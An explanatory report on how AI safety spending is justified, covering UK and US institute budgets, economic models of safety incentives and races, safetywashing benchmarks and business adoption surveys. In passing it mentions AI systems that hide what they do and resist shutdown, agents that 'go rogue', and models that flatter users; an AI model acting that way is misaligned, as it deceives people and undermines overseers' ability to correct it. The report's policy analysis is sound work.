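# How AI safety spending is justified: economic returns and non-economic goods

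## What counts as AI safety spending and as a reason for it

AI safety spending is money, staff time or computing power used to reduce harm from AI systems. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies fund it, and it covers research, testing, technical standards, security and oversight. Some funders expect profit or economic growth, or want to avoid losses. Others want to save lives, improve how people live, or prevent a catastrophe for its own sake. A funder often gives several of these reasons for one grant, although different reasons can justify different work.

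In March 2025 the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers. Ministers and officials defended the fund in the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, citing national security, public trust, wider use of AI by business, economic growth, and people's ability to monitor and stop AI systems that act on their own. Grants go up to £200,000, so the fund pays for 25 projects if every winner asks for the maximum.

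Suppose one applicant for funding wants to make AI tools in hospitals fail less often, a second wants to stop criminals using AI models to plan attacks, and a third studies whether people could still shut down an AI system that hides what it is doing. An official who cares mainly about growth would pick the hospital project, since unreliable tools hold back adoption now. A security official might pick the second project and keep the results secret, which would do little for public trust. The third project may have no commercial use for years, and the best reason to fund it is to preserve human oversight of AI.

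The official reason for funding the institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is visible in its work plan. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the Commerce Secretary turned its mandate towards national security and foreign developments in June 2025. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) justifies a larger budget for CAISI by American technological and market dominance, and lists analysing Chinese models among its tasks. But much of the testing suits either mandate. IFP notes that a loan made before the change of name paid for tests of dangerous capabilities that the new mandate also requires.

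### What the money buys

The main kinds of safety measure are these:

- Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Greenberg, in *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*, describes a fund for it whose partners include Anthropic, Amazon and the Canadian AI Safety Institute.
- Model testing looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before their public release.
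- Standards and assurance set out how to build and check a system, and supply evidence that it passes. In IFP's costing of a fully funded CAISI, evaluations and standards together take $24.6 million a year. The standards would cover matters such as the design of secure government data centres.
- Cyber and biological defence protects the likely targets and leaves the AI model as it is. One example is the £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which will use AI to detect biological threats.
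- Incident response begins after something has gone wrong. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) that go rogue.
- Research on effects on users, and on others whose lives AI changes, asks what happens to people when the system works as designed. The UK's AI Economics Institute, which studies jobs, productivity and living standards, will get an extra £23 million over three years.
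- Public oversight gives officials and legislators the means to judge what companies tell them. IFP would spend $3.5 million a year on bringing technical experts into the US government.

### How much payers spend

Press reports usually put the UK institute's budget at about £66 million a year. Mint gave that figure and also reported £240 million that the institute "got from the British government in 2025" and $10 million a year for the US agency. The official accounts support only part of this.

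The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allocated the £66 million in April 2025 for the financial year 2025-26 alone, and its *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* raised the figure to £69.0 million. The budget for 2026-27 is £60 million, which DSIT (2026) records as a cut of 13 per cent. The £240 million is the total for four years at £60 million a year, from 2026-27 to 2029-30, in the long-range plan that DSIT (2025) published in October 2025. Adding it to the annual budgets for those years would count the same money twice. All of these are research and development budgets.

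In October 2026 the Treasury promised the institute a further £120 million but did not say over what period. If spread evenly over the three years from 2027-28, the money would bring the institute's funding to £100 million a year.

For the US centre, CAISI, $10 million is the better figure for what Congress provides each year, and $15 million for what the centre had available to spend in 2026. Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, in the text that Federal Budget IQ quotes. Members of the US House of Representatives (2026) used the same figures in an April letter asking for full funding. The centre also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP arrives at $15 million by adding one year's share of a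 one-off $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

Gates and Szakal start from a slightly different base, $11.0 million, and put the fiscal 2027 request at $28.0 million, while IFP puts it at $27 million. Some supporters think CAISI needs far more. IFP estimates $84 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman whose bill would write CAISI into law at $20 million a year, told a July 2026 hearing that the true figure would be closer to $100 million.

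Foundation spending is harder to add up. Coefficient Giving, a large US funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, puts most of its AI money into guarding against the worst outcomes. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen explain that choice but give no total, and they call their organisation very small compared with AI funding as a whole. Other pledges, such as the $500 million over five years from Humanity AI, a coalition of US foundations, cover a much wider range of work on AI and society.

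Company spending is the least visible. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the UK's biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The credits buy access to the companies' own models at prices the companies set, and probably cost them less than their face value. CNA also reports that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, a figure that covers everything the company does, not only safety. The core budgets of the British and American institutes together come to about $90 million, less than one per cent of that. A company's total safety spending would be difficult to calculate even with full access to its accounts, because the work that makes a model follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

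Governments also pay for safety work outside their testing institutes. The technology trade association techUK counts at least £415 million for AI security in the UK's October 2026 package, including the institute's extra £120 million (*Budget Bytes*, 2026).

| Item | Amount | Period | What the total includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, core budget | £60 million | 2026-27 | Research and development budget | DSIT |
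| UK AI Security Institute, addition | £120 million | Not stated | Testing, research and technical standards | HM Treasury |
| UK AI security package | £415 million or more | Announced October 2026 | The £120 million above, plus biosecurity and cyber defence | techUK |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Money from Congress only, without the loan | Federal Budget IQ |
| US CAISI, requested | $28.0 million | Fiscal 2027 | Base of $11.0 million plus $17.0 million | Gates and Szakal |
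| All AI work at NIST | At least $55 million | Fiscal 2026 | Research and measurement, including CAISI | Federal Budget IQ |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, model credits | Up to £200 million | Not stated | Access to models for biosecurity work, no cash | CNA |

These rows should not be summed. Some contain others, the periods differ, and a request is not yet a budget.

### Three meanings of "economic"

An "economic" reason for safety spending may refer to any of three things. The narrowest is the private return, the profit that the organisation paying for safety earns from it. The second is the growth return, the rise in national output attributed to the spending. The broadest is willingness to pay, the most money people would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk.

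These returns can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company could spend $5 million on a test that stops its chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. A million people, most of them retired, use the chatbot for health questions. The test lowers each user's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which means ten fewer deaths on average. The company expects to save $2 million in lawsuit costs, so the private return is negative, a loss of $3 million. The growth return is close to zero because retired people add little to measured output.

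Now suppose each user would pay $100 for that reduction in risk. Together they would pay $100 million, twenty times the cost. Dividing by the ten deaths avoided gives

$100 million ÷ 10 = $10 million per death avoided,

which is about the sum that US agencies use as the value of a statistical life, the figure they infer from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death. Nobody buys or sells a life in this calculation. It still puts lives on the same scale as the cost of the test, and it can do the same for privacy, a quiet night's sleep or a lower chance of war, provided people can say or show what they would give up for them.

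So the complaint that economic arguments leave out human life is fair for the first two meanings but wrong for the third. Someone may still make the separate objection that lives should not be given a price at all.

Growth claims also need care. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money yields £8 of net benefits in the long run, and Berger and Oehlsen cite a calculation by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar spent on research returns about $14 to society. Both figures are averages for research in general, and the return on AI safety research might be much higher or much lower.

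### Ends, means and public goods

A final end is something a person values for its own sake, while a means is valuable for what it brings about. Most official defences of safety spending present it as a means. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, saying that the government could not achieve the prosperity it hoped for from AI unless it could mitigate the risks. Growth is also a means. DSIT lists it among its aims alongside higher living standards and a more affordable life, and few people would want national output to rise if nobody lived any better as a result.

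Berger and Oehlsen make both kinds of argument in one essay. They write that preventing global catastrophes is intrinsically valuable and is the central reason their organisation funds AI safety. They also argue that safety helps technology to spread, citing the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. By their account, no new US nuclear plant came online for 30 years after the accident.

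The difference matters when a cheaper substitute is available. If a government funds safety research only because it raises public trust, and an advertising campaign would raise trust as much for half the price, the government has no reason to keep funding the research. A funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe would still fund it, because the campaign would not prevent one.

Willingness to pay can put a money value even on final ends. A person who would pay $100 for a lower risk of death may value living for its own sake. Whether a reason is economic and whether it concerns a final end are therefore separate questions.

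The usual argument for governments and foundations funding safety, rather than leaving it to companies, is that much of it is a public good: nobody can be excluded from the benefit, and one person's use of it does not reduce another's. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs $10 million to develop and would save each of ten companies $3 million once published. The total benefit would be $30 million, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $7 million, so each does better by waiting for another to pay. Berger and Oehlsen apply this reasoning to catastrophic AI risk and add that competition makes the problem worse, because a company that slows down to be careful may lose ground to one that doesn't.

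Countries face a similar problem. If British research makes an American model safer, people everywhere gain, so a Treasury that counts only British benefits will spend too little. The Challenge Fund fits the public-good argument fairly well because researchers anywhere could apply and the institute gave priority to work that would not go ahead without its money.

The argument has limits. A company that protects its own models from theft keeps part of the benefit, and a safety certificate available only to paying customers excludes everyone else. A funder can use the argument to identify who is likely to underpay, but not to work out how much a safer world is worth. To decide on the amount, the funder still needs some final end or some measure of willingness to pay.

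### When the reason decides what counts as safety

The definition of AI safety spending depends on which harms from AI systems it covers, and people disagree about that. This is partly why totals differ so much. CNA's headline describes the October 2026 package as $800 million (about £600 million) of AI security funding, which includes a chip design academy and £30 million for local AI projects. techUK's narrower count is £415 million. Counting only the institute that tests AI models gives £120 million.

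The AI Biosecurity Lab is a borderline case even within the narrower count. A lab that detects dangerous pathogens would be useful in an ordinary flu pandemic, so the £100 million could be counted as public health spending that uses AI. It could also be counted as AI safety spending, because the lab would help defend against a pathogen that someone designed with AI, although it doesn't make any AI model safer.

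Whether research on jobs counts as AI safety also depends on which harms the funder cares about. Losing work to a machine is a harm from AI for anyone concerned with well-being, or with what the economist Amartya Sen calls capability, meaning what a person is really able to do and be. A funder concerned only with extinction risk, the probability that AI kills everyone within some period, would classify the AI Economics Institute as labour policy.

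How much of CAISI's work counts as safety spending depends on the reason for funding it. NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus for CAISI, beginning with the spread of AI through the US economy and including competition with China and the secure deployment of American AI. Someone who funds safety to speed up adoption could count all five. A funder who wants to prevent catastrophe would count the security work, and might count the tracking of Chinese models if it gave warning of dangerous abilities, but would have to ask whether faster adoption raises the risk that the rest of the budget is meant to reduce.

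## When safety is profitable for AI companies

A company that cares only about its private return may still pay for safety. If its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the company can lose the customer, damage its reputation and lose a lawsuit. Safety work prevents some of those losses. A sensible company starts with the faults that are cheapest to fix, so each further dollar prevents a smaller loss than the one before. To make the most profit, it should keep spending until the last dollar saves only one dollar.

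Suppose the first $1 million of testing saves a company $5 million in losses, the second saves $2 million and the third saves $600,000. To maximise profit, the company spends $2 million on testing and leaves the remaining faults alone. Harm to other people does not change that decision unless they can make the company pay, so the profit argument supports only as much safety as the company's own losses justify. That amount depends on who pays for accidents and whether buyers can recognise a safer product.

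### One provider and several clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. One company, the provider, sells access to a language model to several competing firms, its clients, which use it in their own businesses. In Tsoy's example, the clients are travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies suffer the fines and the damage to their reputations, while the provider pays nothing directly.

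The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients choose how much to produce and compete for customers.

Safety training lowers a client's costs according to the formula

c = a + b/n^β

- c is the client's cost per unit of output, including the average cost of accidents.
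- a is what that cost would be with a perfectly trained model.
- b is the extra cost when safety training is at its minimum.
- n is the amount of safety training, counted in training examples.
- β (beta) sets how quickly more examples reduce the extra cost.

If a = $10, b = $6 and β = ½ (invented values), with n in thousands, the unit cost is $13 with 4,000 examples and $12 with 9,000, but does not reach $11 until 36,000. The provider's examples count for less than the client's own, because general training fits a particular business less well.

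A client stops adding examples when the next one would save no more than it costs. If A is the profit the client loses for each dollar added to its unit cost, and λ (lambda) is the price of one example, the stopping point is where

A × βb ÷ n^(β+1) = λ.

The left side is the profit that one more example saves.

Tsoy finds that clients generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profit of the whole industry, meaning the provider and all its clients together. A client with lower costs takes business from its rivals. It counts the new business as a gain, but for the industry much of it is only a transfer. The size of the effect depends on the number of clients, m, and on how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures with a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A client gains more than the industry does from a cut in its own costs, by a factor of

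(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ).

With three clients and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 1.7.

Such a client "overinvests" only by the standard of industry profit. Tsoy also calculates the spending that would be best for consumers and companies together, and the same three clients spend less than that when γ = 0.5. They would spend more than that only if γ were above about 0.78, meaning their products were close substitutes. This standard still omits any harm from accidents that the companies do not pay for. Adding competitors does not always help, because each client then earns less profit and has less reason to invest in anything.

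The provider may also spend too little on safety because its clients keep part of the benefit. Suppose some extra safety work would cost the provider 12 and save each of three clients 10. The total saving is 30, so the work is worth doing. But if the provider can capture only a third of that saving through higher fees, it would receive 10 and lose 2, so it does not do the work. It would do the work if it could capture half the saving, because it would then receive 15.

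In the second case the clients would keep 20 between them and could easily cover the provider's shortfall of 2. But each client bargains alone, and only after the provider has decided how much training to do. With a fourth client, the provider would receive a third of 40, which is more than the 12 it needs. A provider with many clients therefore has a stronger reason to invest.

The model covers everyday errors such as toxic language and bad advice, which more training data steadily reduces, but not catastrophes. It assumes that the clients are alike and that AI does not let one of them drive out the others. Tsoy derives the results mathematically and does not test them on company accounts, so they show how the incentives work but not the dollar value of those incentives.

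### Why competition can also cut safety

A travel agency with a safer chatbot can win customers from its rivals. A catastrophe would hurt every AI company, whichever of them caused it, so preventing one gives a company no advantage over its competitors. A company that delays for safety can also lose its lead.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it first. An early release wins a larger share of the market. Even when the two would earn more in total by waiting, each may release early because it expects the other to. This is more likely if the systems are built on similar technology, because similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, and a head start is worth most when the rival's system also turns out to be safe. The opposite failure can occur if testing reveals little, with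 each company holding back to let the other discover the dangers by releasing first.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, the companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

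*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models such a race between three companies, using illustrative numbers. The companies already have AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and they are working towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent. If they kept racing but raised the share of computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance would fall only to 53.6 per cent.

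The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates of the real risk. In the model, slowing down protects the companies far better than a fivefold increase in safety spending, but no company will slow down enough on its own. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

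The pursuit of profit can still lead companies to hold back if the danger is great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would lose all their future profits in a disaster. They run no risk as long as their AI does not get ahead of safety research, which advances steadily. Suppose their profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced and by 6 per cent if both kept pace with safety research. Racing adds 4 percentage points of growth, so the companies are better off holding back together if racing brings a constant risk of disaster above 4 per cent a year.

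The prospect of losing profits in a disaster does not guarantee that AI companies will hold back. In this model, companies race when the risk is low and cannot sustain a race when it is high. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can persist. Restraint is harder if companies can hide their newest AI models, because one company can build a lead before the other responds. The companies also consider only their own lost profits, so they would give a disaster that killed many people no more weight than one that only put them out of business.

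Some experimental evidence suggests that rivalry changes behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were losing a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often, and that players reacted to their opponent's last move. Running a company differs from playing a game, so the experiment provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in the AI industry.

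Speed and safety conflict less for some products than for others. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model with a "safety tax", the performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe. The tax is small where buyers refuse anything unsafe, as with self-driving cars. Competition should raise spending on safety that customers treat as part of a product's quality. It is more likely to cut safety work that delays a release and mainly protects people who are not customers.

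### Customers, courts and insurers

It is uncertain how strongly real markets reward safety, and the evidence is thin. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) wrote *Who Will Make Money on AI?* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with funding from Coefficient Giving. Drawing on dozens of interviews, they expect demand for safety to depend on who the customer is.

Businesses could become a strong source of demand for safer AI. They tend to be cautious, especially in regulated industries where a failure could bring lawsuits, and they already provide most of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI expects them to provide about 40 per cent of its revenue by 2030. But a cautious business may also decide not to buy AI at all. Gertz and Kilcrease cite US Census Bureau surveys in which only 18 per cent of firms used AI for any business function. Firms that want a safer product can struggle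 to find one, because AI companies publish safety information in different formats and mainly for technical readers.

Consumers probably demand less safety. A person may worry that their own data will be stolen but not that the same AI model makes it easier to attack a power grid. Governments are cautious buyers, but they may also press a company to loosen its safeguards, which was the issue in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. When a company keeps a model for its own use, no outside buyer can ask for safety, and AI companies already use such models to write the code for their successors.

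The Civitas Institute is more hopeful about competition, arguing that a competitive market can deliver AI that does what people intend if consumers understand the risks, and that new disclosure rules such as California's SB 53 are helping. Better information would help buyers avoid products that endanger them, but it would do less about dangers to everyone else, because even well-informed customers have little reason to pay to prevent those.

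Courts can make a company pay for harm that its customers ignore. Gertz and Kilcrease describe US law on AI liability as highly uncertain. Section 230, a US statute, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it probably does not protect AI companies, whose systems produce the content themselves. Courts are hearing cases about people who committed suicide or murder after intensive conversations with chatbots.

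More liability does not always produce more safety. In Tsoy's model, if a regulator moves part of the clients' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and spends the same amount on safety. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits, and companies may invest less in safety as a result.

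Choi and colleagues calculate how much liability a company without competitors should face. The share of the harm it pays for should equal its share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus the benefit to consumers. If consumers gain as much as the company earns, for example, the company should pay for half the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would delay some products that were worth releasing, because the company receives only half the benefit. This rule is not enough when the company has competitors, because releasing first still gives it an advantage.

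Insurance could reward safety before any accident happened if insurers charged careful companies less. To do that, insurers must estimate the risk. Gertz and Kilcrease report that some major insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies because they cannot estimate its risks with any precision. A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI, but that market is still underdeveloped.

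### Safetywashing

If buyers cannot easily judge safety, a company can profit from appearing safe. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word to mean presenting improvements in model capability as improvements in safety. It lists public relations and the wish to attract grants as motives.

To see how easily this could happen, they collected AI models' results on standard tests, or benchmarks, of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using a statistical method that finds the main dimension on which the models differ. For 26 chat models, this score captured about 71 per cent of the variation. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean the two rankings were identical, and they treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

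| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
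| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway. That model would probably also flatter its users more and know more about biological weapons.

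A property that correlates highly with a model's capabilities can still be important, since a hospital benefits from a truthful AI model regardless of how it became truthful. Ren and colleagues conclude only that such properties will probably improve as models become more capable, so safety researchers may do more good working on other problems.

The models in the study are now long out of date, and later results are more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. Models' headline scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 76 per cent with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they labelled correctly had a correlation of only 16 per cent.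 The link with capability therefore depended on the measure used.

Another weakness of the headline score was that a program answering "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models in different orders.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar lack of agreement across 56 benchmarks. Tests that share a safety label, such as "bias" or "refusal", rank models less consistently than tests that share a capability label. The tests may still be sound, because a word like "bias" covers several different things. But a single safety score is a poor guide for customers comparing products, and a company can choose to publish a score on which it does well.

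### What profit funds and what it leaves out

Companies seeking profit invest most dependably in reliability, because a business soon notices when an assistant gets its orders wrong. They also train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, up to the point where the chatbots refuse so often that customers leave. Companies will pay to protect their brands too, which can mean improving filters for abusive language or publicising a flattering test score.

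Governments and foundations should be careful about paying for safety work that companies already have a financial reason to do. In Tsoy's model, clients cut back their own safety training when the provider does more. The product becomes safer only once the provider does more than the clients would have done in total on their own. A public grant for more reliable chatbots might likewise replace money that companies would have spent.

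A company's profits don't reflect harm to people who are not customers and cannot sue. They also don't fully reflect very large losses, because a company can't lose more than it has. An accident that cost $100 billion would ruin a company worth $100 billion, and so would one that cost a hundred times as much, so the company has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the second. Safety methods that rivals could use for free are public goods, so companies have little financial reason to pay for them. They also have little financial reason to slow down when a rival is close behind.

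The hospital project from the earlier example could therefore probably find a commercial backer, while the study of shutting down a deceptive AI system would more likely need government or foundation funding.

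## How governments argue from growth and national security

Governments pay for some of the safety work that companies have little reason to do, yet they often defend it in commercial terms. AI will make the country richer, ministers argue, only if people trust it enough to use it. The full argument has four premises:

1. Distrust of AI, and accidents involving it, hold back its use.
2. Safety spending reduces the distrust and the accidents.
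3. Wider use of AI raises national output.
4. The money raises output more when the government spends it on safety than when it spends it on something else.

All four have to hold. Suppose AI adds £10 billion a year to a country's output, and a £100 million safety programme raises the use of AI by 2 per cent. If that contribution rises in proportion, the growth return is £200 million a year. If the programme makes people feel better about AI but nobody uses it more, the growth return is zero. If spending the £100 million on staff training would have raised use by 3 per cent, a government that wants only growth should pay for the training instead.

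The national security argument does not depend on the premises of the growth argument. A government may want to stop terrorists from using AI to design a weapon even if doing so adds nothing to economic output. Official documents often mix the two arguments, as Britain's have for years.

### The British case

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that can do many different tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* already contains most of the growth argument. It argues that work on safety and reliability would give businesses and the public the trust to adopt AI, and that wide adoption might triple the growth rate of national productivity. The money was for computing infrastructure and buying AI for public services, so the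 taskforce started out promoting AI at least as much as testing it.

Sunak gave a different reason, one that would hold even if AI never raised output, when he appointed the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. He said in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the country owed it to its children and grandchildren to make sure AI develops safely.

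The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. By spring 2024 its goal was to test the most advanced AI systems, according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announces a criminal misuse team that will work with the Home Office. It says the institute will "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government argued that the institute would raise public confidence in AI, which would increase uptake and so bring growth, but it offered no evidence for any of these steps.

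Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that his department was addressing bias through other schemes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added that the government could not ignore risks from AI models themselves, as opposed to criminals misusing them. So the institute dropped bias, which the department continued to address, and kept the research that matters most to people worried about losing control of AI.

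The narrower remit suits the security argument better than the growth argument. Someone who expects an AI system to turn down her loan application unfairly has a reason to avoid it, even if it refuses to help make nerve gas. Kyle wrote that the change matched what the public expects of such a body, but he cited no survey.

The institute's money comes from a growth programme. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute's £240 million for the four years from 2026-27 is part of the £2 billion that ministers gave the AI Opportunities Action Plan, their programme for spreading AI through the economy. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* review of the first year, ministers wrote that the country would succeed only if people were confident that AI is safe.

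In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a new package of AI spending. HM Treasury set out most of it on 24 October, and the Budget added more on 28 October. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports a £40 million unit for rogue AI agents, first announced in the Budget. Professional Security gives £140 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, compared with £120 million in the Treasury's earlier text, and techUK lists a further £60 million for AI projects across government.

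| Purpose | Announced on 24 October | Total after the Budget | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | £415 million | £455 million | Biosecurity (£165m), the AI Security Institute (£120m), cyber defence (£130m), rogue agents (£40m) |
| Domestic AI firms | £138 million | £158 million | Investment in British companies, government contracts for them, chip design |
| Adoption and economic effects | £68 million | £128 million | Local partnerships, a prize for useful AI, economic research, cross-government projects |
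| Total | £621 million | £741 million | |

Two-thirds of the first version went to security. Koopman also reports £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities, which would raise the security total to £479 million.

HM Treasury justifies security spending by arguing that growth depends on it. It says AI's economic opportunities will "only be realised" if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. The word "only" is too strong, because some of the gains have come before the defences. The Treasury itself reports that AI already helps National Health Service clinicians analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month. The weaker claim that insecurity reduces the gains is easier to defend.

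Events that week supported the weaker claim, because services went offline and could produce nothing, whatever their users thought of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. In Britain, 32 government services went offline for a time, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*.

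### What firms say is stopping them

The most detailed British evidence for the first premise is DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 firms between February and May 2025. Only 16 per cent used AI, and 80 per cent neither used it nor planned to. Interviewers asked firms what had prevented them from adopting AI, and then how significant each barrier was.

DSIT stresses that ethical concerns came out as the most significant barrier, with a score of 80 per cent. But only the firms that had named a barrier rated it, and few had named ethical concerns. Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough share of all firms for which each barrier was significant:

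| Barrier | Firms that named it | Of those, called it significant | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

On this reading, ethical concerns are a serious obstacle for about one firm in six, while more than twice as many can't see what they would use AI for. A safety institute also cannot remove some of the ethical worries, such as job losses and less human contact, by testing models. Most businesses told DSIT that their doubts about trusting AI had not stopped or delayed them.

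An Australian survey supports the opposite conclusion. *AI adoption insights* (Leaver 2026) reports that around 65 per cent of small and medium-sized firms not adopting AI gave distrust of its decisions, or a wish to keep human control, as a reason. Firms could give more than one reason, and 54 per cent said that AI was not relevant to them. The surveys may differ partly because DSIT's list of answers has no option for distrust. The 65 per cent figure also combines two attitudes. An owner who thinks that AI makes mistakes might change her mind after seeing good test results, but one who simply wants to make her own decisions probably would not.

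Later British research also puts practical barriers first, though in a different order from DSIT's survey. In *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, small and medium-sized firms name cost (53 per cent) and skills (46 per cent) as the biggest barriers. CBI and Oliver Wyman's *The Adoption Decade* (2026) lists an unclear business case first. It also lists uncertain regulation and worries about data and suppliers, which better safety standards might ease.

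People can also use a technology they distrust. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, cites a poll in which 32 per cent of Americans trusted AI and infers that low trust will slow its spread. But Alsop (2026), in *AI trust fails to keep pace with rate of adoption*, describes an industry survey in which the share of UK organisations using AI rose to 64 per cent even though confidence lagged. The survey is weak evidence, and its figure is four times DSIT's, but it illustrates why a poll of trust cannot measure use.

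### Three Mile Island and the fall in reactor orders

Surveys of attitudes may miss the effect of a single frightening accident. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and many writers blame the accident for ending the growth of US nuclear power. The Saturday Evening Post (2019) describes an industry brought almost to a standstill. Berger and Oehlsen say that no new US plant came online for 30 years, which is wrong if they include plants already under construction, since many of those opened in the 1980s. New orders did stop, but they had nearly stopped before the accident.

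US reactor orders fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. In 1974 alone, electricity companies postponed about half of all nuclear projects because their finances had worsened and they expected demand to grow more slowly, according to an official report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The companies eventually cancelled every plant they had ordered after 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics, Supporters of Nuclear Power See It Nearing a Point*.

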